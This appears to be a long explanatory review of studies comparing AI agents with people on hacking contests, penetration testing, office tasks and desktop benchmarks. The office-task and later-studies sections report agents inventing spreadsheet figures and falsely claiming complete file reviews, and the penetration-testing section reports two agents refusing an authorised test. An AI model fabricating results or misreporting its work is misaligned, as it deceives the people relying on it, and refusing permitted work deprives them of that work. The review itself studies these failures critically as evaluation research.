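- Once the agent had confirmed how the program's decryption worked, the person prompted it to look at more of the code. It then found a further step that it had to reproduce, and recovered the flag.

The two extra solves raised the agent's score from 4,900 to 5,700, which would have won the contest. But that score isn't a fair contest result, because the developers knew which challenges the agent had failed and returned to them with extra time and a larger budget. Tang and colleagues also don't report how the agent would have done on another attempt without help, so some of the improvement may have come from trying again.

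### Whether the agent or the environment failed

The missing display and the blocked download were both environment faults, but the agent didn't need a display. It eventually solved the challenge by reading the code, which it could have done from the start. A skilled person on the same machine would probably have tried a few fixes and then switched to static analysis. Recognising a dead end is part of solving a challenge, and Tang and colleagues saw agents fail to do it elsewhere. On a coding challenge, Claude Code misunderstood the problem's story and kept rewriting the same solution until it ran out of time.

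So the environment caused the first error, and the agent's persistence turned it into the failure point. It is harder to tell how much each contributed, because the person repaired three things in one run. The test from *Who Broke the System?*, which replaces one action and reruns everything after it, might well have found no decisive step here. A better experiment would have given the sandbox a virtual display and let the agent try again without help. If the agent had succeeded, that would have shown that the environment caused the zero.

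The agent might still have failed with a working display. Even after the first two repairs, it needed prompting to examine the rest of the code. The results tables show that only one of the 43 human teams solved this challenge, although people could presumably open a window on their own laptops. The missing display stopped the agent at a step that was easy for people, but later steps were hard for almost everyone.

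Logs from the other agents support this. Claude Code and the NYU agent found the hash, a scrambled form of the password, but couldn't recover the password from it. The *Cybench* agent never found the hash. All four scaffolds scored zero on the challenge, and they stopped at three different steps.

Tang and colleagues also attribute some of these failures to the environment. They conclude that such problems don't seem to have affected the agents' performance, since the agents scored so well overall. But a high overall score doesn't show this, because an agent can come second in a contest and still fail one challenge because a display was missing. An evaluator who wants to know whether the agent can reverse-engineer a program needs to know about that failure.

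Faults like this are common in hacking tests. Lee and colleagues found that 26 of the 210 problems in the older collection needed changes, for example because files were missing or the set-up didn't match the original. People in a live contest can report a fault to the organisers and have it fixed, but an agent running alone usually has nobody to tell, so the fault affects its score.

### Reverse engineering without running the program

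The display problem does not arise when neither people nor models can run the program, as in *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers gave nine models two small programs that 48 people had analysed in an earlier study. Both groups used the same kind of static analysis tools, and the researchers scored each written analysis on the same seven points of understanding.

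They compared the models with the ten people who had done best for the time they took:

| | First program (out of 7) | Second program (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |

The three strongest models matched the best people and finished in about 11 minutes per program, while the people took 75 minutes on the first and 47 on the second. Two programs are a small sample, but the result makes it hard to argue that reverse engineering itself favours people. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly even though the task didn't involve running anything, so removing that step isn't enough to bring agents up to the human level.

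Doria and colleagues also showed how much a model's score can depend on the interface. Gemma 4, a much smaller open model, averaged 3.2 points on the first program when it had to fetch pieces of code through tools. When the researchers put all the decompiled code (an approximate reconstruction of the source) into its prompt, it averaged 6.8, as good as the best people. It had struggled largely with finding and assembling the code, which a person with the same software on screen would probably think of as browsing.

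Most failures in reverse engineering seem to have less to do with the set-up. In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) divided the work into stages and tracked how far nine Claude and GPT-5 models got on 88 challenges. The agents had disassemblers, debuggers and other standard tools. On hard challenges they usually laid out the program's structure, then stalled on working out what its central algorithm did or what input it would accept. Few of these runs succeeded even with more budget, persistence or reasoning effort. By contrast, an agent stuck on a missing display needs only a display or a reminder that it can do without one.

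### What newer agents still needed from people

The models in the campus contest date from 2025 or earlier, and agents have improved a great deal since. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a RAND study by Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), reused challenges that people had struggled with the year before. Those people had up to eight hours and the help of chatbots from August 2025, but almost never solved the harder challenges. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

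The agents still had minimal help from the researchers, who worked around processes that had hung. This required no knowledge of hacking. It was closer to the first two repairs in the pair-hacking case than to the third, since it dealt with the machine and left the reasoning to the agent. Without this help, which an attacker would have no reason to refuse, the evaluation might have recorded some failures on challenges that the agents could otherwise solve.

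These contests are also becoming less useful for human baselines. Pogorelec reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in Hack The Box's 2026 contest had their own agents. Because the strongest human results increasingly come from teams that include AI, evaluators who want to know how hard a new challenge is for people alone will have to run a separate test.

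## Professional penetration testers and agents on one university network

Penetration testers, whom organisations hire to attack their own systems and report the weaknesses, don't know in advance where the weaknesses are or how many exist, whereas entrants in a hacking contest know there is a flag to find. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) gave this job to ten professionals and several AI agents on the same university network in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. The researchers, from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the security company Gray Swan, built a new scaffold, ARTEMIS, for the test.

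ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It reported nine valid weaknesses, and 82% of its submissions were valid. It missed a weakness that eight of the ten professionals found and exploited another that none of them exploited, and the interface was a major reason for both.

### A live network

The test took place on a real network that staff and students were using, not in a sandbox. Jones (2025), in *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*, identifies it as Stanford's computer science network. It had about 8,000 machines, mostly running Unix, and the researchers did not add or remove any. People and agents worked from the same kind of virtual machine, with a student's access rights.

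A tester on a network this size has to choose where to look, tell serious weaknesses from harmless oddities and decide when to stop. Contest challenges require much less of this, and very different scaffolds can get similar scores on them. On *Cybench*, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the challenges in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, the benchmark's own scaffold. On the Stanford network, the same model scored 53.2 points in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent. Another research agent, Incalmo, found nothing at Stanford because its rigid plan stalled while it was still surveying the network. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Incalmo had reached its targets in 37 of 40 environments in a laboratory evaluation.

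A live network also makes the test harder to control. The researchers banned destructive actions, and one of them watched each agent throughout, ready to stop it. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked, so the results don't show whether the human testers or the agents could have avoided detection. The staff then fixed the weaknesses, so nobody can rerun the test on the same network with a newer model. The human testers found 49 different weaknesses between them, but there is no complete list to score against, so nobody knows what share of the total they found.

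### The testers and the scoring

All ten professionals held security certifications, and most had discovered significant flaws in widely used software. Each received a flat $2,000. The researchers asked for at least ten hours of work and gave them access for four days, whereas most penetration tests last one to two weeks.

The six existing agents were Codex, Claude Code, Incalmo, MAPTA and two versions of CyAgent. ARTEMIS differs from them mainly in how it divides the work. A supervisor model keeps a task list and starts helper agents, up to eight at a time in this test, each with instructions written for its task. A separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. When the supervisor decides it has finished but time remains, the scaffold summarises its progress and starts a new session.

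Lin and colleagues tested two versions of ARTEMIS. One used GPT-5 throughout, and the other used a mix of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first 10 hours counted.

The researchers scored each valid finding on how hard the weakness was to detect (D), how hard it was to exploit (E), and how serious it was (W). D and E run from 1 to 10. W is 8 for a critical weakness, 5 for high, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for a purely informative finding.

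- If the tester exploited the weakness: D + E + W
- If the tester only confirmed that it was there: D − 0.2 × E + W

A tester therefore earns 15 points for exploiting a critical weakness with a D of 2 and an E of 5, and 9 points for only confirming it.

### How firm the second place is

| Tester | Valid findings | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 of 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with mixed models | 9 of 11 | 95.2 |
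| Second professional | 8 of 8 | 90.0 |
| Third professional | 13 of 13 | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 of 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 7 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 19.4 |
| Claude Code, MAPTA and Incalmo | none | none |

Most of the existing agents did worse than most of the people. Codex beat two professionals, and CyAgent beat none with either model. Claude Code and MAPTA scored zero because they refused the task, so their scores don't measure hacking skill. The models they used did the same work inside ARTEMIS without refusing.

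ARTEMIS's second place depends partly on the scoring, which the researchers designed to reward technically difficult work over the easy finds that penetration testers usually prioritise. It also ranks second on seriousness alone, but third on difficulty alone and third by number of valid findings. The rule about unexploited weaknesses has the largest effect. If confirming a weakness earned full difficulty points, the third professional would move up to first and ARTEMIS would drop to third. It would still be ahead of eight of the ten people, so its place near the top doesn't depend on the scoring.

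Chance is harder to rule out because, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, their sample was too small for meaningful statistical tests, and each version of ARTEMIS had only one scored run. The gap between ARTEMIS and the second professional was 5.2 points, less than the value of a single critical finding. That professional noted a vulnerable directory server early on and planned to return to it, but never did. Other testers earned up to ten points for the same weakness. ARTEMIS is less likely to lose points this way because it can immediately start a helper agent on a promising target while continuing its other work.

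In an appendix, Lin and colleagues describe comparing this professional's approach with that of ARTEMIS and then designing a second version of the scaffold. If the scored runs used that version, ARTEMIS benefited from the professional's work on the same network.

The paper's headline figures also mix the two versions of ARTEMIS. Lin and colleagues compare a cost of $18 an hour for ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional, but the $18 version, which used GPT-5, finished seventh. The version that finished second cost $59 an hour.

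### The remote console

One of the network's weaknesses was a web page that let anyone who opened it control a Windows computer. The researchers rated it critical but gave it the lowest difficulty score, 1 out of 10, for both detection and exploitation. Eight of the ten professionals found it.

ARTEMIS could not operate a browser window. It looked up known problems with the product online, submitted some minor configuration errors it found on the page, and moved on. It missed one of the easiest critical weaknesses on the network, but the ten points for finding it wouldn't have changed either version's place, so the ranking alone doesn't reveal the miss.

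The missing browser doesn't fully explain the failure. Lin and colleagues later gave the GPT-5 version hints about four weaknesses that people had found and it had missed. They tried five levels of hint, with one run of up to two hours for each. The agent found the console with a medium hint and when told only which machine to examine, but missed it with the strongest hint. In the paper's text, the medium and strongest hints are the ones that worked, but the results table doesn't match. With one run per level, this pattern looks more like luck than an effect of the hints.

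Still, the two successes show ARTEMIS could find the weakness without a browser. A person who opens the page sees a Windows desktop and knows at once something is wrong, but ARTEMIS had to infer this from text. It also tended to move on once it had something to submit. It succeeded in eight of the 20 runs across all four weaknesses and found each weakness at least once. Lin and colleagues conclude that it had more trouble recognising weaknesses than exploiting them.

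Some systems have relied on a person to fill this gap. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) tested an older penetration-testing system in which a human operator described the screen to the model whenever a step needed a graphical interface. Lin and colleagues expected better computer-use agents to remove many of these obstacles. That seems likely, given Gemini 4 Argon's strong results on Linux desktop tasks in *OS-Omni*, but a model can use those skills only if its scaffold gives it access to a graphical interface.

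### The page that browsers refused to load

In another case, six of the professionals found a weakness in a server's management page, but none found the same weakness on an older server. The older server's encryption was so outdated that modern browsers would not load the page, and the professionals gave up. Both versions of ARTEMIS reached the page with a command-line tool that could skip the browser's security checks, and both exploited the weakness.

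The professionals worked on the same kind of virtual machine, so they could have used a command-line tool too. They seem to have given up when the browser refused. In the campus contest, an agent made a similar mistake when it kept trying to open a program's window instead of reading the code.

The human results on the older server would make this weakness seem harder to find than it was. None of the ten professionals found it there, but most had found the same weakness where the page loaded normally. The older server's outdated encryption was a minor obstacle for an agent that already worked from the command line.

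### False findings

The human testers submitted 71 findings, two of which were invalid, including one duplicate. The two versions of ARTEMIS together submitted 22, seven of which were invalid, also including one duplicate.

Some of these errors also came from working without a graphical interface. ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in to a system with a default password because the server returned a code that normally means success. The login had failed, and the server had sent ARTEMIS back to the login page. A person using a browser would have seen the login form again and known that the password hadn't worked.

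Markovic describes a review of 111 studies in which agents repeatedly made the same mistake of taking plausible output as proof that an action had worked. The review recommends that the model carrying out an action should not also decide whether it succeeded. ARTEMIS already had a separate module for checking findings, but only 55% of the GPT-5 version's submissions were valid, compared with 57% for Codex and 80% for CyAgent with the same model. The samples are small, but they give no sign that the module solved the problem.

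False findings did not lower ARTEMIS's score, because the formula adds up only the valid ones. In a paid test, the client's staff would have had to investigate every false finding.

### Ten hours for people and for agents

The people and agents had the same ten-hour limit but worked for very different lengths of time. Jones reports that Codex stopped after 17 minutes and CyAgent in under two hours, while only one person was still submitting findings after eight hours. ARTEMIS was the only tester to submit anything after eight and a half hours.

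Codex and CyAgent failed partly because they stopped too early. They mostly reported what a scan could reveal and then declared the job done. ARTEMIS's helper agents are a modified version of Codex, so part of ARTEMIS's advantage probably came from its supervisor, which kept assigning them work.

ARTEMIS also had nearly three helpers working at once on average, so it did more work in its ten hours than a person would. The highest-scoring professional had an advantage too, having studied the public part of the network before receiving the virtual machine. The time the professionals spent actively working did not correlate with their success, partly because some started long scans and came back later for the results.

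### Later comparisons

In *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, the security companies Wiz and Irregular compared agents with an experienced penetration tester on ten lab challenges modelled on real break-ins. The tester had already solved all ten. Agents using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved nine, most of them for less than a dollar per success.

The agents had the most trouble when they needed to look somewhere new. The one challenge they never solved required searching a company's public code for leaked passwords, but they kept attacking its website instead. Another depended on a folder left open to the internet, which an experienced tester would find quickly. The agents guessed folder names from lists they had written, and when the right name wasn't on the list, they turned to far more sophisticated attacks. When the researchers gave the agents the whole domain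 instead of a single website, the agents found fewer of the flags, at 2 to 2.5 times the cost.

Wiz also used an agent to investigate a real security incident. It made about 500 attempts over an hour and found nothing. A human investigator then found the cause in about five minutes. The comparison favours the human, who had watched the agent fail and then searched with a much longer list of possible addresses. The agent spent the hour on three addresses from an earlier search. Wiz Research and Irregular say agents trust their prompts too much, but a person given the same three addresses might also have spent a while on them.

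Newer agents can do much longer security tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research that applied METR's time-horizon method with ten security professionals. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that take experts about three hours. They were limited to two million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. That is probably too few to show their full ability, since AISI considers even 2.5 million a relatively low limit and has seen agents still improving at 100 million.

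The AI Security Institute (AISI) has since moved its own tests on to whole simulated networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke into the hardest of these networks in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Zero Energy has stronger defences than AISI's earlier networks, and its designers planted no route in, so the models had to find their own, as the testers did at Stanford. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. It also notes that no security team was defending the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start.

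## Office tasks compared step by step

Researchers found failure points in the hacking contest and on the Stanford network by going back through logs. For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded people and agents doing the same office work, then matched the people's steps to the agents'.

The study compared four AI agents with 48 hired freelancers, three for each of 16 tasks, who all had professional experience in that kind of work. The tasks included checking attendance records, matching invoices, drafting a job description and designing a company's landing page, and they ran in a sandbox that imitates a software company. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source scaffold OpenHands with two different models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Each agent tried each task once.

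The freelancers could use any software, and about a quarter of their recordings involved AI tools, so the human baseline includes some AI-assisted work. Compared with people who didn't use AI, freelancers who used it for a single step worked 24.3% faster, while those who gave it the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to review and debug its output.

### From keystrokes to steps

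A recording tool logged every click and keystroke the freelancers made, with a screenshot each time. The average recording had 5,831 actions, because each typed letter counted as one. Merging consecutive keystrokes and scrolls reduced this to 981. The agents averaged 34, since an agent can type an entire file in one action.

Records this different can't be compared action by action, so Wang and colleagues converted them into workflows, which are sequences of steps that each have a goal:

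1. Software compares consecutive screenshots and cuts the recording where the picture changes sharply, for instance when someone switches from a browser to a code editor.
2. A language model rejoins pieces that belong together. Widening a column, putting a header in bold and adding borders become one step, formatting the sheet.
3. The model describes the goal of each step, then groups small steps under larger ones until it reaches the whole task.

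The model matches steps in one workflow with steps in the other, and the researchers correct the matches by hand. The main measure, alignment, is the share of steps across both workflows that have a match. If a person takes five steps and an agent takes four, and four of the person's steps match three of the agent's, then seven of the nine steps have a match and the alignment is 78%.

The paper's headline figure is that people and agents share 83% of their steps, almost always in the same order. Its appendix puts the figure at about 75% for all pairs of people and agents. Alignment reaches 84% only between agents that reached the end of the task and people who worked without AI. That 84% is still as high as the alignment between two people.

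The similarity largely disappears when the matched steps are broken into smaller ones. At that level, the agents' steps aligned 34.9% with those of people who used programming tools and 7.1% with those of people who didn't. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which agents usually reached the same main goals as people through different actions, made fewer corrections, and often left out side goals such as asking for help.

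### Scores, time and cost

| Skill | People | Average of four agents | Manus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing (2 tasks) | 94.4% | 64.6% | 83.3% |
| Design (2) | 91.7% | 60.6% | 62.5% |
| Engineering (4) | 91.7% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Data analysis (4) | 82.3% | 52.1% | 71.9% |
| Computation (4) | 71.5% | 49.3% | 67.4% |
| All (16) | 84.6% | 47.3% | 53.0% |

Wang and colleagues report that the agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5% lower than people's. These figures must be percentage points, because the agents' overall rates, 34.5% to 53.0%, were 31.6 to 50.1 points below people's, which is close to the reported range. In relative terms, the agents' rates were 37 to 59% lower.

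The success rates also include partial credit. Each agent tried four data-analysis tasks once each, so all-or-nothing scoring would give a multiple of 25%, but Manus scored 71.9%.

Much of the gap comes from engineering, where Manus scored zero. On the other 12 tasks it averaged about 71%, compared with 82% for people. Besides writing code, the engineering tasks required configuring software and launching servers, which agents often had trouble doing. ChatGPT Agent also struggled to access the sandbox's websites, probably because of security and login restrictions. If so, the environment caused some of its failures. Outside engineering, both people and agents did best at writing, followed by design, data analysis and computation. That order could easily be due to chance, since each skill had only two to four tasks.

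On tasks that both agents and humans completed, the agents took 88.3% less time, which makes them about 8.5 times as fast. The cost comparison covers only OpenHands, which averaged $0.94 per task with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. The freelancers charged $24.79 on average, so the agent cost 90 to 96% less. But those averages include tasks the agent failed and leave out the cost of having someone check its work.

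### The bills an agent didn't read

One task required workers to copy figures from images of bills into a spreadsheet. People found the bills trivial to read, although computation tasks like this one were the group they did worst on. One agent failed to extract the figures. It put plausible made-up numbers in a spreadsheet and carried on, without mentioning this in its recorded reasoning.

The agent failed to read the images, but its later steps looked normal. Anyone who checked only for a spreadsheet would have counted the task as finished. Checking the figures against an answer key would have revealed that they were wrong but not why, since a misread digit or a mistake in addition can also produce a wrong total. An evaluator might then conclude that the agent was bad at arithmetic.

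The workflow method could miss the problem too. Wang and colleagues found that the step descriptions often just repeated the instructions. They give the example "create a Python script to extract data from 5 receipts just viewed", when the agent had made up five entries. That description would probably match the step in which a person read the receipts, so the fabrication would count as a step the agent and the person shared.

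If the agent had stopped and reported that it couldn't read the bills, the evaluator would have seen exactly where it failed. But if its training rewarded it only for producing a file, the invented spreadsheet would have earned a higher reward than an honest report. Wang and colleagues suggest that such training may encourage fabrication.

The researchers then gave the agent a person's workflow for the task as an example. This time the agent opened the bills one by one, extracted the figures and got the spreadsheet right. It could therefore read the bills, and its first approach seems to have been the problem, though a second try without the example might also have worked.

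A better method helped the other agent, but it didn't help Manus when it got stuck looking for the files it needed for a data-analysis task. Manus seemed to know what to do but couldn't navigate the file drive. People found this step easy, as they did the one the other agent struggled with. Once a person had collected the files, Manus completed the analysis correctly, and the work took 68.7% less time than a person needed alone.

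Later studies have found more cases of invented data. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that was combining results from earlier animal-feed studies when a tool returned a message that the numbers were in images the agent couldn't read. The agent assumed values and reported precise-looking statistics based on them. The invention was visible in the log because the agent had written in code comments that it was reconstructing the data. The paper describes such invention as rare. In *PRBench* (2026), a test of reproducing physics papers, some agents whose simulations failed filled the output files with made-up data instead. The files were in the required format, so the fabrication was hard to detect from them alone.

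Agents much more often conceal that they have skipped work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review sets of files, and used the logs to check which files they had opened. The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the final report either falsely claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. The material was short enough to fit in every model's context window, so its length did not prevent a complete review.

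Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. The study had no human baseline, so it doesn't show how often people would skip a file without saying so.

### Writing code and working by eye

The agents in the office study used programs in 93.8% of cases, even for design. People more often worked in Excel, PowerPoint or the design program Figma, looking at the result as they went. Each method makes different steps easy:

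| Step | Writing code | Working by eye |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning 10,000 rows of data | Fast, with one rule for every row | Slow and prone to slips |
| Copying figures from images of bills | Needs text-recognition software, which may misread them | Easy |
| Writing a Word document | Usually means writing in another format and converting it | Direct |
| Adjusting a layout | Precise, but the result is out of sight | Easy to judge and correct |

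People who wrote code ran into the same difficulties. One freelancer tried to process the bills with code, searched for text-recognition software, got poor results and gave up. When ChatGPT Agent tried to design something in Figma, it spent many steps working out how to use the program, then went back to writing code. How hard a step was depended on the method as well as on who was using it, as with the page that the penetration testers' browsers would not load.

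The time a task takes a person can be a poor measure of how difficult it is for an agent. A person might need all day to clean 10,000 rows by hand, while an agent could do it with a short script. A person can copy five bills by eye in a few minutes, but an agent that only uses code could fail. Ranking these two tasks by human time would put them in the wrong order for that agent.

People working by eye also check their work as they go, since they see each figure as they enter it in the sheet. A program can write a whole file without anyone seeing it, so checking becomes a separate step that is easy to skip. Agents also skip it in the long desktop workflows covered in the next section. Wang and colleagues found that proficient people checked their work more often when they produced it with code.

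Some differences involved work the instructions didn't ask for. Two of the three people who designed the landing page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, while all four agents made only a laptop version. An employer would probably notice this, but a checker that tested only the stated requirements wouldn't.

### Everyday tasks in late 2026

The models in the office study are now well out of date. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 newer models on 100 everyday tasks based on patterns in more than ten million real requests to AI assistants. A typical task gives the model a request of about 40 words and nearly 200 files, including emails, calendars, receipts and saved web pages, some of them outdated. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4%.

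These scores can't be compared with the 47.3% from 2025. The tasks are different, and most give no credit unless the agent meets every criterion. The agents also worked through a terminal and other software tools, so ShellBench doesn't test whether they can operate a program by looking at the screen. It also has no human baseline, so it can show where agents fail but not whether people would find the same steps easy.

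In one task, agents had to choose a restaurant for four friends and write a short note explaining the choice. One restaurant's saved web page said it was open, but a newer email said it had closed for a private event. Another had two branches, and the available table was at the wrong one. Two of the friends had allergies, and one had to be back at work by 8:45. The agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts but passed the task in only 152. In 331 attempts, the only fault was that the note didn't name all the required sources.

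The request asked for the exact files behind the budget and timing, but the grading required five particular sources. A note that gave the correct booking time without naming the confirmation email would fail, and a person might well have left out a source too. The pass rate was only 29%, even though agents almost always made the right choice. In the bills task, by contrast, the spreadsheet looked finished despite a failure at an early step.

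When Koc and colleagues removed the criteria about naming sources, the score of GPT-6 Astra, the best model, rose to 70.5% on the whole benchmark. It rose to 74.7% when they also removed the criteria about outdated information.

Astra's results also varied between attempts. It passed 75.1% of tasks at least once in three tries but only 48.8% all three times. Koc (2026), in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, points out that some of this variation may come from the grading. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models being tested, graded 90 of the 100 tasks. In a sample of its decisions, human graders disagreed with 16 of its 80 fails and 12 of its 198 passes. When a task has seven or eight criteria, wrongly failing one of them is enough to fail a good answer.

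Of the attempts that met all the correctness criteria, 9.9% still failed because they broke a safety requirement. In a task about replying to a clinic, for example, the agent needed a private calendar entry to choose an appointment but wasn't supposed to reveal it. Some of the safety failures were omissions. In the public tasks, agents most often failed the requirement to make sure someone could pick up a child from school, and an answer that never mentioned the pickup failed it.

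The choice of scaffold made little difference to average scores, which ranged from 42.9% to 45.2% across the five scaffolds, though it mattered far more in the hacking contest. The scaffold could still affect where a model failed. In the restaurant task, naming sources was GPT-6.1 Sol's only failure in eight of nine attempts with OpenAI's Codex, but in one of nine with OpenClaw. OpenClaw was developed by the OpenClaw Foundation, where Koc works.

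## Long desktop workflows and the moving pop-up

Unlike ShellBench, *OSWORLD 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, tests whether agents can operate programs by looking at the screen. Its 108 desktop workflows take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. When the benchmark came out in June 2026, the best agent completed 20.6% of them. In a hotel-booking workflow, an agent kept missing the close button on a moving pop-up.

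### A desktop with its own bank and inbox

The workflows include claiming travel expenses, applying for a visa document, rebuilding a machine part from an engineering drawing and editing a video to match another one. A small team of trained annotators wrote about 90% of them, using tutorials, online discussions and their own work. Nearly two thirds of the workflows require at least two applications or websites. The median task in the first OSWorld, an older benchmark from the same lab, took people about two minutes.

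Live websites change their layouts and block bots, so the researchers built 31 of their own, including an email service, a bank and a team chat. They renamed most of them (Gmail became MailHub), partly so that an agent that closed a tab wouldn't end up on the real site. Because they run the sites, the researchers can also change a task while the agent is working on it, by sending an email or chat message with new requirements. Some tasks leave out necessary information, and the agent has to notice and ask a simulated user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays the user and answers only from facts the task writers supplied.

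When the agent stops, the grading software compares the computer's final state with a list of checkpoints, about 27 per task on average. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint met, but a task counts as complete only if the agent met them all. An agent that met each of 27 checkpoints 95% of the time would complete only 25% of its tasks, if its misses were independent.

One agent worked on the expense claim for 493 steps. It read the reimbursement policy, found the receipts in the inbox, checked them against the bank's records, took the employee number from an old claim and wrote a script to assemble the attachments. But it got the location for the daily allowance wrong and left a few images out of the attachments. The run received a partial score of 76% and counts as a failure in the completion rate, which gives no partial credit.

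### Scores in June and in the autumn

Claude Opus 4.8 had the best results in June, completing 20.6% of tasks with a partial score of 54.8%. Each attempt cost about $72, or roughly $350 per completed task. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of tasks with a partial score of 49.5%, at about $25 per attempt. On a corrected version of the first OSWorld, Opus 4.8 had completed 83.5%.

Scores have risen a lot since then. The company Steel tracks published results and notes how each one was obtained:

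| Model | Partial score | Completed | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | not given | Tasks that work offline |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.5% | not given | Tasks that work offline |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | not given | Tasks that work offline, best of three runs |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Run by Snorkel AI, a partner in the benchmark |
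| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta's own scaffold |

In late November, Steel had no results for the newer Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

The order of these models means little, because changing the set-up can change a score by more than the gaps between them. Opus 5 has at least four partial scores. Snorkel AI measured 68.3% and Anthropic 70.6%, while OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 70.2% for a run by the benchmark's creators on the offline tasks. A table that Anthropic published with Fable 5.1, reproduced on the website Tabbit, lists 75.4%, which is probably higher because of the modified tasks and grading. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) noted in September that the official leaderboard hadn't changed since 25 June, so most of the newer figures come from the companies that make the models.

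The step limit also affects scores. Yutori lists partial scores for Claude Opus 4.7 of 20.3% with 150 steps, 39.8% with 300 and 49.1% with 500. GPT-5.5 scored 46.7% with 150 steps and gained less than three points when allowed 500, because it could send several actions in one step while Opus sent one at a time. A 150-step limit would therefore have made Opus look less than half as capable as GPT-5.5, although the two were level at 500 steps.

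### Are tasks that are easy for people easy for agents?

Yuan and colleagues sorted the tasks by how difficult they were for people and for agents. A task counted as easy for people if it took them less than 30 minutes and hard if it took more than two hours. It counted as easy for agents if five models' average partial score was above 70% and hard if it was below 30%.

| Human difficulty | Hard for agents | Number of tasks (inferred) |
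|---|---|---|
| Easy (under 30 minutes) | 44.4% | 4 of 9 |
| Medium (30 minutes to 2 hours) | 57.4% | 35 of 61 |
| Hard (over 2 hours) | 76.3% | 29 of 38 |

Only 11.1% of the tasks that were easy for people were also easy for agents. Yuan and colleagues conclude that agent difficulty broadly follows human difficulty except on these tasks. They attribute the exception to demands such as reacting quickly and checking images by eye.

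The exception is based on very few tasks. The paper gives percentages without group sizes, but only groups of 9, 61 and 38 produce them from 108 tasks, so the 11.1% is one task out of nine. If the nine tasks were a random sample of short desktop jobs, the true share that agents find hard could be anywhere from about 19% to 73%. The paper's percentages for how many steps agents used on human-easy tasks fit a group of 53 and can't come from nine, so the researchers may have sorted the tasks differently for the two analyses.

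The measure of agent difficulty also made it hard for any task to count as easy. The five models were probably those in the paper's detailed score tables: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, MiniMax M3 and Qwen 3.7-Plus. The last two had partial scores of about 22% across the benchmark. If they each scored 20% on a task and the other three completed it perfectly, the average would be 68% and the task wouldn't count as easy. Almost two thirds of all tasks were hard for agents by this measure, so the human-easy tasks were easier for agents than the rest.

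The human times are also approximate. Two annotators each chose a time range for every task, such as 10 to 30 minutes or two to five hours, and the researchers combined the midpoints. With ranges that wide, a task can easily end up in the wrong group.

Completion rates give a clearer picture. Yuan and colleagues report them for four models in five bands of human time, and the last column here pools all four:

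| Human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Four models together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24% | 20% | 16% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19% | 19% | 15% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 163 minutes to 6 hours | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Longer tasks were clearly harder to complete, as METR's time horizons would suggest. The step limit may explain some of the decline for Opus 4.7, which ran short of steps or time in about a quarter of its runs. But GPT-5.5 almost never did, and its completion rate fell just as far. Longer tasks may also have more checkpoints to miss.

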